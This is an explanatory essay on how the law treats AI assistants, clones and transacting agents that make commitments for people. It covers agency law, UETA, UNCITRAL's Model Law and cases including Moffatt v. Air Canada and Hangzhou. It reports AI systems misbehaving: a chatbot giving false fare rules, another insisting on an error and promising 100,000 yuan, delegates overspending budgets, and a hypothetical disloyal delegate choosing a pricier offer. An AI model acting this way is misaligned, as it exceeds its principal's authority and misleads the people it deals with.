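# How an AI Speaking on Behalf of a Person Should Handle Binding Commitments

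## What it means for an AI to speak for someone

An AI system speaks for a person or an organisation when it writes, talks or acts towards others in their name. Examples include a chatbot that answers staff in the manner of their chief executive and an assistant that emails a landlord to arrange a viewing. People have long done the same work for each other, as when lawyers settle cases for clients or buyers order stock for shops. Judges developed agency law, the rules on when one person's words bind another, with these human go-betweens in mind.

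Each case involves a principal, a delegate and a third party. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the AI speaks, the delegate is the AI system, and the third party is whoever the delegate is speaking to. Suppose a woman wants a second-hand piano and tells her AI assistant to find one and get the price down. She is the principal, the assistant is the delegate and the seller is the third party. (The company that built the assistant sits in the background. The assistant doesn't speak for that company, though the company's engineers decide a good deal about when the software stops to ask her something.)

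Technology companies call software like this an "AI agent". In law, an agent is someone with the power to change another person's legal position. It's far from obvious that software can be an agent in that sense, so "delegate" is the safer word.

### Avatars, clones and transacting delegates

Delegates vary a great deal in how much they decide for themselves, and for legal purposes this matters more than how lifelike they are.

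An avatar makes the fewest decisions for its principal, because it is a synthetic face or voice that reads out text somebody has already approved. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several avatars at Wasabi, a cloud storage company. A manager there built the first because the head of sales was in Switzerland and couldn't easily film a video for a meeting in Dallas. A marketing executive later used hers to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese, and the chief marketing officer used one to present at a board meeting he couldn't attend. If an avatar commits its principal to something, a person wrote or approved the words first, much as with a recorded message. Translation is a partial exception, because a principal who reads no Japanese can approve only the English script and has to trust the software to translate it correctly.

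A clone is software that answers questions in a particular person's manner. The principal supplies writing, recorded speech and some instructions, and the software composes a new answer to each question. Nobody approves that answer before the third party gets it. Lennybot, the clone of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, has about 100 conversations a day. When the journalist Sarah Kessler asked it about an imaginary company selling peanut brittle to children, it answered that her real customers were the parents. Rachitsky had presumably never published a view on peanut brittle, so the clone determined the substance of the answer as well as the wording. Clones do this within whatever limits their instructions set, but they usually can't take actions such as making payments or sending email.

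A transacting delegate sends email, fills in forms, haggles, books and pays. The principal gives it a goal and perhaps a budget, and the software works out which sites to visit, whom to write to and what to propose. It can act without approval unless its makers or its principal have required it to stop and ask.

Product names are a poor guide to whether a system is an avatar or a clone. Customers Bank's chief executive said his "AI clone" had delivered his prepared remarks on an earnings call, as Burleigh reported in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone* (2026), but something that only reads prepared remarks is an avatar. Harvard Business School has video "avatars" of its professors that ask students follow-up questions and give advice on their pitches, which makes them clones.

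### Which words carry legal weight

Most of what any delegate says has no legal effect. A commitment is a statement that does have one, and it can take several forms. Around the piano they might look like this:

- An offer sets out terms that the other side can turn into a contract just by agreeing. "I'll pay $900 if you can deliver on Saturday."
- An acceptance agrees to an offer and so makes the contract. "Yes, $900 and Saturday."
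- A promise undertakes to do something, or not to do it, in future. Courts usually enforce one only if the other side gave something in return or relied on it. "We'll hold it for you until Friday."
- A representation of fact tells the other side that something is true, and can make the principal liable if it's false. "The soundboard has never been repaired."
- An admission concedes a fact that hurts the principal, and the other side can use it as evidence later. "Yes, our movers scratched your floor."
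- A waiver gives up a right that the principal holds. "Don't worry about the late delivery, we won't claim for it."
- Consent permits something that the other person would otherwise have no right to do. "You can record this call."

A binding commitment doesn't require formal language, or even words. Clicking "place order" can make a contract just as a letter can, so a delegate that never converses with anyone may still commit its principal several times a day.

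Some statements bind nobody. "Terrible weather for moving a piano" is small talk. "It has a beautiful tone" is an opinion, and a buyer who later finds the tone dull has no legal claim. "She'd probably go to about $900" is still negotiation, though barely, because it gives the seller nothing definite to agree to. The line between opinion and fact can depend on who is speaking. "It's in good condition" is close to opinion when it comes from someone clearing out a relative's house, but a buyer may fairly take it as a statement of fact when it comes from a delegate speaking for a dealer who has inspected the instrument.

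Whether a message commits someone depends largely on context. If a thread has been about viewings, "Friday works" only settles a time for a viewing. If the seller's last message was "$950 delivered, I could do Friday", the same two words may well be an acceptance. Courts in common-law countries generally ask what a reasonable person in the listener's position would have understood, and give little weight to what the speaker privately meant. That rule is awkward for an AI delegate because chat software tends towards warm, accommodating phrasing, which a listener can take as a yes.

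### Delegates now in use

Jeremy Allaire runs Circle, which issues a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar). He used Anthropic's model Claude to build a clone of himself from his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications. It began as a drafting aid called the "Jeremy Allaire skill". Allaire liked the results enough to open it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now try an idea on the clone before bringing it to him, The Straits Times reported.

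Such a clone commits nobody to much when staff use it as a sounding board. But staff also ask a chief executive whether a project can go ahead or whether last year's bonus scheme still stands, and a fluent yes to the second question looks a lot like a promise. Kenny Pyle, an analyst at SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, has raised an everyday version of the problem, in which an employee gets one piece of advice from the clone and another from a manager, and has to choose. The employee is a third party here even though everyone works for the same company.

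Meta has planned something similar for Mark Zuckerberg. According to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), the AI is based on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on company strategy, and is meant to make employees feel more connected to him. Reports in April 2026 described the project as at an early stage, with Zuckerberg himself helping to train and test the AI, according to Quartz. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) distinguishes it from a "CEO agent" that handles tasks for him. Whatever Meta's reasons for keeping the two separate, doing so is practical because a clone that talks to thousands of people doesn't need the power to send or sign anything, though people may still act on what it says.

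AI delegates that can make transactions have reached the general public faster. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, a set of personal assistants inside ChatGPT. A Dot can, among other things, browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Each one has its own cloud computer and browser and can link to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

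A Dot keeps working unprompted after the user closes the app, for example by watching an internet bill for a price rise or checking flat listings against a budget. It asks for approval before actions that OpenAI treats as sensitive. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

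Buying has the firmest check. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, so far only in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the software can pay without seeing the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, so it's fair to say that the user made the commitment and the software prepared the purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI aims to give the software more control over time, and that some retailers and service providers have banned AI agents from their platforms.

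An approval check at the point of payment misses commitments that don't involve a payment. An email that reads "yes, we'll take the flat from the first of the month" may bind a tenant before they pay anything. The software will hold a message like that for approval only if it recognises the message as an acceptance and then classes it as sensitive.

For now, a Dot can text only its own user, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). But Keverenge reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy one into a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits everyone. The other people on that thread will be dealing with a delegate they didn't choose and whose instructions they can't see.

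Meta released its rival product, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an assistant that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) reports that it reads the user's email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with the user's card. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. It distinguishes permission to read something from permission to change it, puts time limits on both, lets low-risk tasks through, and stops for the user's approval before anything consequential. Meta says every action leaves an audit trail.

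The word "consequential" is difficult to apply because the legally important step in a negotiation can come well before payment. Once Muse has sent the piano seller a definite price and delivery date, the seller can accept and there may be a contract, so asking the user for approval only at payment is too late.

Within weeks of its launch, Muse accounted for 72% of the traffic from the main sources of AI-agent visits to websites, as listed by the security firm Human Security (McKay, *Mark Zuckerberg*, 2026). That figure measures web traffic, so it is weak evidence of how many deals Muse has struck or how large they were.

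In the piano example, the woman had meant to stop at $900, but her assistant has just written to the seller, "$950 is fine, see you Saturday."

Whether she owes $950 depends mostly on what she told the assistant it could do (its actual authority) and what she led the seller to reasonably believe it could do (its apparent authority). A separate question is how the assistant arrived at $950. Perhaps she never gave it a limit and it guessed from what she had paid for other things, in which case it matters how accurate such guesses are. If it had no sound basis for a guess, should it have offered the seller a price subject to her approval, asked for an hour to check with her, or given no figure at all?

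## How an AI's words come to bind a person

When a person sends a friend to negotiate the price of a piano, agency law offers two main ways for the friend's "$950 is fine" to bind that person, and both depend on what the person did beforehand. Software doesn't properly fit either one, because only a person can be an agent. Legislatures have dealt with much of this problem by bypassing agency law and treating what the software sends as the user's own message.

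### Actual and apparent authority

American lawyers usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made rules that is not itself law but that courts often follow. Under section 1.01, agency exists when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first.

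An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done, based on what the principal has said or shown to the agent. Few principals spell everything out, so actual authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably take the instructions to imply. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had authority to spend the $150 because the boss was in a hurry and gave no budget, but would not have had it if the boss had set a limit of $100.

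The piano case is similar. If the seller was asking $1,200 and the woman told her friend only to get the price down, the friend could reasonably think the instruction allowed agreeing to $950. If the woman said "nothing over $900", the friend had no actual authority to agree to $950.

The woman might still owe the money through apparent authority if the seller reasonably believed that the friend could agree a price, and if that belief traces back to something the woman did. The friend's own assurances, such as "She told me I can go to a thousand", don't count, however convincing they are. But if the woman texted the seller "my friend will sort out the price with you", she is probably bound to the $950, even though she had privately set the limit at $900.

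DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares two American cases that reached opposite results on how much a principal must do to be bound by someone else's words. In the first, a man named Albert Arillotta emailed the railway company CSX from an address at recoveryexpress.com and bought old railcars for scrap. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced and his own firm had ceased to exist, so CSX sued Recovery Express, which had shared its office with him and given him the email address. CSX lost. The court reasoned in 2006 that a company email address shows some connection with the company but is little evidence of what its holder may agree to, since otherwise the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president. DeMott says business cards and headed paper are equally weak evidence, but a job title can be stronger because it indicates what kind of business the person does.

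In the other case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals at which audiences could compare the live voice with the recording. The company had authorized its booking agent to promise singers a fee only out of each recital's takings, but the agent promised an unconditional fee, as was normal in the music trade. The singers had no way of knowing about the restriction and no reason to suspect it, so the court held the company to its agent's terms.

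These cases suggest how a court might treat the delegates now in use, if it applied apparent authority to them at all. Giving a Dot its own email address shouldn't by itself persuade anyone that the software can sign a lease. Staff have more reason to rely on a clone that their company presents as the chief executive's double, because the chief executive's name suggests the authority that comes with the job. An employee might ask the clone whether last year's bonus scheme still stands, which is a question that chief executives do answer. The company could weaken any claim based on the clone's reply by telling staff clearly, and in advance, that the clone is for trying out ideas and can't confirm anything about pay.

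Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. It ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe in it, so withdrawing a permission in an app's settings doesn't end it for a seller who has no way of knowing about the change. A principal who did nothing to suggest authority can still be liable under a related rule called estoppel if they carelessly caused the third party's belief, or knew of it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it, and the third party then acted on it to their detriment. A user who reads their AI's correspondence and sees a seller turning other buyers away because of a deal the AI had no authority to make would be wise to write to the seller that day.

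### Why a program isn't an agent

All of this assumes an agent who can agree to act, form reasonable beliefs and owe duties. Under the official comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent because it isn't a person. It is instead an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its reporter, puts programs in the same class as typewriters, calculators and fax machines. She also compares them with ships, which don't hire their own lawyers even though maritime law sometimes makes the ship itself liable.

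In one respect, a person is more exposed when a tool speaks for them than when a human agent does. If a human agent exceeds a private limit on their authority, the limit protects the principal unless the third party can show apparent authority. An employer can also escape liability for an employee who goes off on what lawyers call a "frolic". According to DeMott, users of software have no such defence. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine malfunctioned.

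Suppose the woman set a limit of $900 and never contacted the seller herself. She could refuse to pay if her friend agreed to $950, but if her software did, then on a strict reading of the instrument rule the acceptance would be her own and the limit would not protect her against the seller. She would have to rely on the rules about mistakes and unexpected actions, which have their own conditions.

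Courts haven't settled whether to go this far with software that picks its own figures. The comment dates from 2006, when a typical "electronic agent" reordered stock that was running low.

### Statutes that attribute the message to the user

American legislatures adopted the instrument view before the Restatement appeared. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), usually called UETA, is a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states to pass. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its definition of an "electronic agent" covers a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing it. (The term is unfortunate, because the official comment describes the thing as a machine and a tool.)

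Under Section 14, a contract can form even if no human agreed to it. In West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, including when the human does something they were free not to do and knows, or has reason to know, that it will make the software complete the deal. An example is pressing "accept" on a price the software has proposed.

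Once a contract can exist, the next step is attribution, which determines who is a party to it. Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the official comment says this includes acts done through the person's human agents and electronic tools. The party relying on the record can prove the link in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A face scan in ChatGPT Wallet would be strong evidence. For an email that a delegate sent at 3 a.m., the seller would need logs showing that it came from the user's account and from software the user had set running.

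Attributing the message to the woman doesn't settle its legal effect. Under section 9, that depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties, and otherwise on ordinary law. UETA isn't a general contract statute, as an explanatory text on file with the Alaska Legislature explains, and it leaves the substantive rules of contract unchanged. So "$950 is fine, see you Saturday" is an acceptance only if it would have been one had the woman typed it herself.

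The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but it explicitly requires that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress didn't define when an action is attributable, so a seller who relies on E-SIGN has to use section 9 of UETA or the common law to show whose action it was. The condition matters most when it is unclear who controlled the software, for instance because a thief used the user's password to instruct the delegate.

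The most developed text outside the United States is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, published with a guide for governments. UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, but it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Article 5, much like section 14 of UETA, bars courts from denying effect to a contract, or to a single step such as an offer, solely because no human reviewed it. Courts may still deny effect on other grounds, such as a term in an existing contract that requires a human signature.

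Article 7 covers attribution in more detail than either American statute. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what a system does, that procedure applies. A second-hand marketplace could therefore state in its rules that anything a registered delegate sends counts as coming from the account holder. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Attribution doesn't require the user to have known about the individual steps the software took, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent it.

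When Muse writes to a piano seller, its user could be Meta, which runs the servers, trained the model and decided when the software stops for approval, or the woman who switched it on and told it to find a piano. UNCITRAL's guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. The factors it lists include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action itself, who benefited, the type of contract and what is customary in the trade. Meta and the woman each have some control, but the other factors favour treating her as the user, since she started the search and the piano is going to her house. The guide also distinguishes the user of a system from a company that operates it as a service, so running the servers doesn't by itself make Meta the buyer.

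Agency law leads to a similar result because a principal must have a right to control the agent. DeMott describes a case in which a business gave $8,000 to a website and presumably hoped to gain from the publicity. The business wasn't the website operator's principal, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no say over what the operator published. Meta may profit from people's piano purchases, but profit alone wouldn't make it a party to them.

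Article 7 covers only attribution, which UNCITRAL defines as linking an output to a person instead of to the machine. It leaves liability to other law. It also leaves agency law in place, because the person using a system may be doing so for someone else. If a purchasing clerk uses a delegate to order steel for a manufacturer, the delegate is the clerk's tool and the clerk is the manufacturer's agent. Whether the manufacturer has to pay then depends on the clerk's actual or apparent authority.

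### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and tribunals have so far addressed company chatbots more than personal delegates. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the airline's site with the opposite rule, that the airline wouldn't consider requests once travel was complete. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying after travel.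 Moffatt bought flights there and back for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a tort, or civil wrong, that doesn't depend on a contract. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it had caused him a loss. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found all five. He said that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't, and that Air Canada hadn't explained why people should check the chatbot against the linked page.

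Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He treated the chatbot as part of the website, no different from a static page. The argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are often liable for what their agents tell customers.

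Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and didn't decide that a chatbot's promise is a contract, though the decision is sometimes read that way. Contract came up only as a defence, which Air Canada failed to prove because it relied on terms in its tariff but didn't produce them. The difference matters because a careful company can defeat a claim for negligent misrepresentation, whereas someone who has made a contract generally has to perform it however careful they were.

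In money terms, though, the result was close to enforcing the chatbot's answer. Damages in this tort are meant to put the victim where they would have been without the false statement, and Moffatt's evidence was that they wouldn't have flown at such short notice at full fare. Rivers took the bereavement fare as the flights' market value and measured the loss as the difference between that and the price paid. With taxes and charges, the flights were worth $979.48, so Air Canada owed $650.88, the amount Moffatt would have got back if the airline had honoured the 90-day rule. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

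The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent. It came from an online small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an Air Canada employee presented the airline's case. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though Hedley expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regarded it as a small step beyond earlier decisions about pre-programmed tools.

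### The 100,000-yuan promise

In the other case, the chatbot's words bound nobody. On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university on behalf of a sibling who was applying to college, and it gave him wrong information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right. According to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, it then told him, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The chatbot conceded the mistake when he pasted in the university's own admissions information. Liang took its advice and sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

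Under Chinese law, the question is whether there was a "declaration of intent", an outward expression of will meant to have legal effect. The court held that there was none, for reasons set out in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报. An AI isn't a legal person, so it couldn't be the developer's agent, representative or even messenger. The developer also hadn't used the model to set or convey its own intentions. Ordinary social expectations and business practice didn't yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. And there was no evidence that the developer had ever indicated it was willing to be bound by the model's output.

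Liang also claimed in tort for the wrong information, and lost that claim too. The court required proof of fault and found none. The developer had displayed warnings about accuracy on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had used methods such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents before it answers. Liang had no evidence of a missed application or any other loss. Neither side appealed. The full judgment still wasn't public in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so readers must rely on the court's notice and press accounts.

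### Did the law differ, or the chatbot's job?

It's tempting to conclude that Canada holds companies to their chatbots' words and China doesn't. Swapping the facts of the two cases suggests otherwise.

If Liang had sued in British Columbia, he would probably have lost. He couldn't show a loss, and the claim that succeeded for Moffatt requires one. Reliance would have been a problem as well, because by the time the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan he was already telling it that it was wrong. (Rivers did write that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, which taken literally might cover almost anything a chatbot produces. But he still required Moffatt to prove reasonable reliance.)

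Moffatt's prospects in Hangzhou are harder to judge, but they would have been much better than Liang's. The chatbot still wouldn't have been a legal person, but the rest of the court's reasoning on the promise in Liang's case depended on what the developer had done and what the user could expect. An airline that puts a chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its refunds is quite plausibly using a tool to convey its intentions. Customers rely on airline websites for that information every day, and a refund of several hundred dollars is an ordinary offer for an airline.

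The two cases differ mainly in whether the company had presented the system as speaking for it. Air Canada had done so with its chatbot. The Hangzhou developer had released a general-purpose chatbot, and nothing suggests that it had presented the program as handling claims on its behalf.

The two decisions differ on how much care is enough. A link to the correct page did not help Air Canada, whereas general warnings helped the Hangzhou developer considerably. This difference has a lot to do with each chatbot's job. CTILS reports that the Hangzhou court thought it technically unrealistic to expect a developer to check every answer to every possible question. An airline can check what its chatbot tells people about one of its own fares.

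A personal delegate is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, and the user is in the airline's position. The woman sent her assistant to deal with the seller, who had good reason to think that its messages about price came from her or had her approval. Meta or OpenAI would be in roughly the same position as the Hangzhou developer. If Liang had used the same app to accept a place at the university and promise a deposit, the university would surely have expected Liang to pay.

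### Tool, agent or specification

Lawyers disagree about whether "tool" is still the right word for such software. UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as having no will or legal personality of their own, and avoids the word "decision" for what they do. The Air Canada and Hangzhou decisions fit that view. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) interprets the Hangzhou ruling as treating AI as a tool provided by its creator. But calling software a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is at a given moment, so tests like UNCITRAL's are needed. In the Hangzhou case, the developer had made the chatbot, but Liang was using it.

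A more basic objection is that an AI's words may not express its user's will. A typewriter produces the letter its user had in mind, and even an automatic stock-ordering program follows rules that somebody wrote. Desai and Riedl point out that engineers could, at least in principle, list everything such older programs might do, while a system built on a language model can produce practically any sentence. If the woman never thought of $950, it's a stretch to say the figure expresses her will. UNCITRAL's working group discussed a partial answer, inferring the user's state of mind from how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which the user started it, but left the matter to judges.

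Some scholars want to borrow more from agency law. Desai and Riedl cite several, including Jonathan Zittrain, who wants society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. They also cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who want the law to ascribe intentions to AI programs while holding people responsible for using them. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that the law would eventually need to recognise increasingly independent software as a legal person.

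The analogy is attractive because agency law already has rules for helpers with discretion. A court could ask what the woman's instructions implied and what the seller could reasonably believe about them, and could treat $950 differently from $5,000. Under the strict tool view, both figures would bind her, and a court would have to rely on the law of mistake to release her from the $5,000.

Desai and Riedl think treating software as a legal agent is a mistake because software doesn't consent to anything and the threat of a lawsuit can't discipline it. They also worry that legal personhood would create liability shields, letting companies blame the software as Air Canada tried to. They propose treating agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and having engineers build systems that meet it.

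A human agent has a duty to act only within actual authority. For software, part of the equivalent is the application programming interface (API), the fixed format in which one program can make requests of another. A delegate that can buy only through a shop's API can make only the kinds of request that the API allows. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) identifies two duties that engineers have neglected, loyalty and disclosure. A delegate would be disloyal if, asked to find an item for under $500, it found offers at $450 and $425 but picked the $450 offer because the delegate's maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach their duty, but the user of the software may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Disclosure would tell third parties who the principal is, so that they can decide whether to deal with the principal. AI companies mostly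 train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai would extend those aims to include loyalty and disclosure.

This is good advice for whoever builds the assistant, but the seller can't use it to work out who owes the $950 when the assistant gets it wrong. The API part also works better for shopping than for haggling, because a shop's server can reject an order in the wrong format, but no server will reject an email that says "yes, we'll take the flat". For now, the instrument rule and the attribution statutes are the safest guide to who has to pay. Agency law is more useful for judging what a reasonable third party would have believed and what the software should have done.

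### The missing warranty of authority

When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal isn't bound, the third party can bring a claim against the agent. Anyone who purports to make a contract for someone else implicitly warrants that they have the power to do so. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* explains that this warranty arises automatically because third parties have to be able to trust what agents tell them about the agents' authority. Singapore Law Watch's guide to Singapore law contains the same rule.

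Suppose the friend had a limit of $900 but agreed to $950. The woman had done nothing to suggest that the friend could go that high, and she refuses to pay. If the seller then finds that nobody else will pay more than $800, the friend owes the seller the lost $150, unless the woman later adopts, or "ratifies", the deal.

An AI delegate can't warrant that it has authority, since it isn't a person and has no money. If it writes "I'm authorised to agree a price", nobody is liable for that statement in the way a human agent would be. The statement doesn't create apparent authority either, because that has to come from something the principal did. The seller might try suing the company that made the software, but has no contract with it, and a negligence claim for purely financial loss is often difficult. The principal also loses a possible remedy, because software can't repay what it overspends.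 Riedl and Desai note that a human agent who spends $150 against a limit of $100 may have to make good the extra $50.

A delegate's "yes" also gives the seller weaker evidence that the woman agreed than a friend's would. A friend who might have to pay $150 themselves has a reason to call her before saying yes, while a delegate runs no such risk.

How much this harms the third party depends on which theory the courts adopt. Under the strict instrument rule, the seller seldom needs a warranty, because the message counts as the woman's own and the seller can sue her. If courts instead let her rely on a private limit, as she could with a human agent, the seller would lose the claim against her and have no agent to sue instead. That is a strong reason not to apply agency law's limits on authority without also making someone liable for what the delegate says.

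When a human acts for the principal through an AI delegate, the human's warranty of authority may still apply. For example, a clerk who uses a delegate to order steel purports to contract for a manufacturer, so the steel supplier can sue the clerk if the clerk had no authority to buy.

An old exception may suit delegates better than the rule does. As Woodward sets out in *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, an agent gives no warranty if they honestly disclose all the facts about their authority and let the other side judge for themselves. A delegate can't compensate a piano seller, but it can write, "I'm an AI assistant. I can agree to anything up to $900, and above that she has to confirm." The seller then knows not to turn away other buyers because of a $950 offer from the delegate. The woman may not like this much, since it also tells the seller exactly how high she will go.

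## When the third party cannot hold the principal to the words

Suppose the woman's assistant had agreed to pay $5,000 for a piano the seller had listed at $1,200. If a court treats the software as her tool, that message is as much hers as "$950 is fine" would be. She still probably wouldn't have to pay, because the seller must have realised something had gone wrong, and contract law doesn't usually let people take advantage of a mistake they have noticed. Courts find this rule harder to apply when no human on either side saw the price until after the software had made the deal.

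### UNCITRAL's two conditions

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, which would attribute the $5,000 message to the woman, has a separate rule for unexpected actions in Article 8. The official guide starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. Article 8 makes an exception, under which the other party can't rely on the output if both of these conditions hold:

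- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

The first condition depends on what the woman could reasonably have expected when the software acted, regardless of what she actually expected. Relevant factors include the type of transaction, trade customs and any information she had about how the system works. During the drafting, "unexpected" was explained as covering outcomes that the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if they had known. The second condition is met if a reasonable person in the seller's position ought to have known.

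The $950 acceptance fails the second condition, because a seller asking $1,200 would take $950 as ordinary haggling and couldn't know about a $900 limit. It probably fails the first as well, since someone willing to pay $900 would hardly call $950 a fundamentally different deal. So she owes the $950. The $5,000 acceptance meets both conditions, because buyers don't offer four times the asking price and sellers know this. Article 8 provides no way to replace $5,000 with a fair price, so the likely result is no sale.

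An action can be completely unexpected and still bind the principal. If the assistant bought two pianos from different sellers at $900 each, she could truthfully say that someone looking for a piano expects to buy only one. But neither seller would know about the other, so she would have to pay both.

The first condition is hard to apply to AI. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that reasonableness is an uncertain standard for a technology that people should expect to behave unexpectedly. It cites a study in which AI systems shopping for a phone spent substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time. A user who knows this can't easily claim that they had no reason to expect overspending. Read literally, Article 8 would then protect users less as AI's failures became better known, even against a seller who had spotted the error. A court can avoid this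 by asking whether the woman could have expected this particular action, a $5,000 bid, rather than whether she knew that AI makes mistakes. UNCITRAL's guide supports that reading, since it refers to the circumstances of "the particular action".

A country can enact the Model Law without Article 8. Some of those involved in the drafting thought that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs and that a new rule might interfere with it. Even where a country adopts Article 8, the parties can agree on a different rule, and the ordinary law of mistake still applies.

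### Trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known decision on mistake in contracts made by software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program did about 98% of the market-making there, placing orders so that other people had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the list of available orders thinned out.

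B2C2 traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. The software calculated its prices from other people's orders. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it could keep running when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's system calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. The next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

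Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of the two customers' mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But everyone involved had left the trading to software, so no one at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened.

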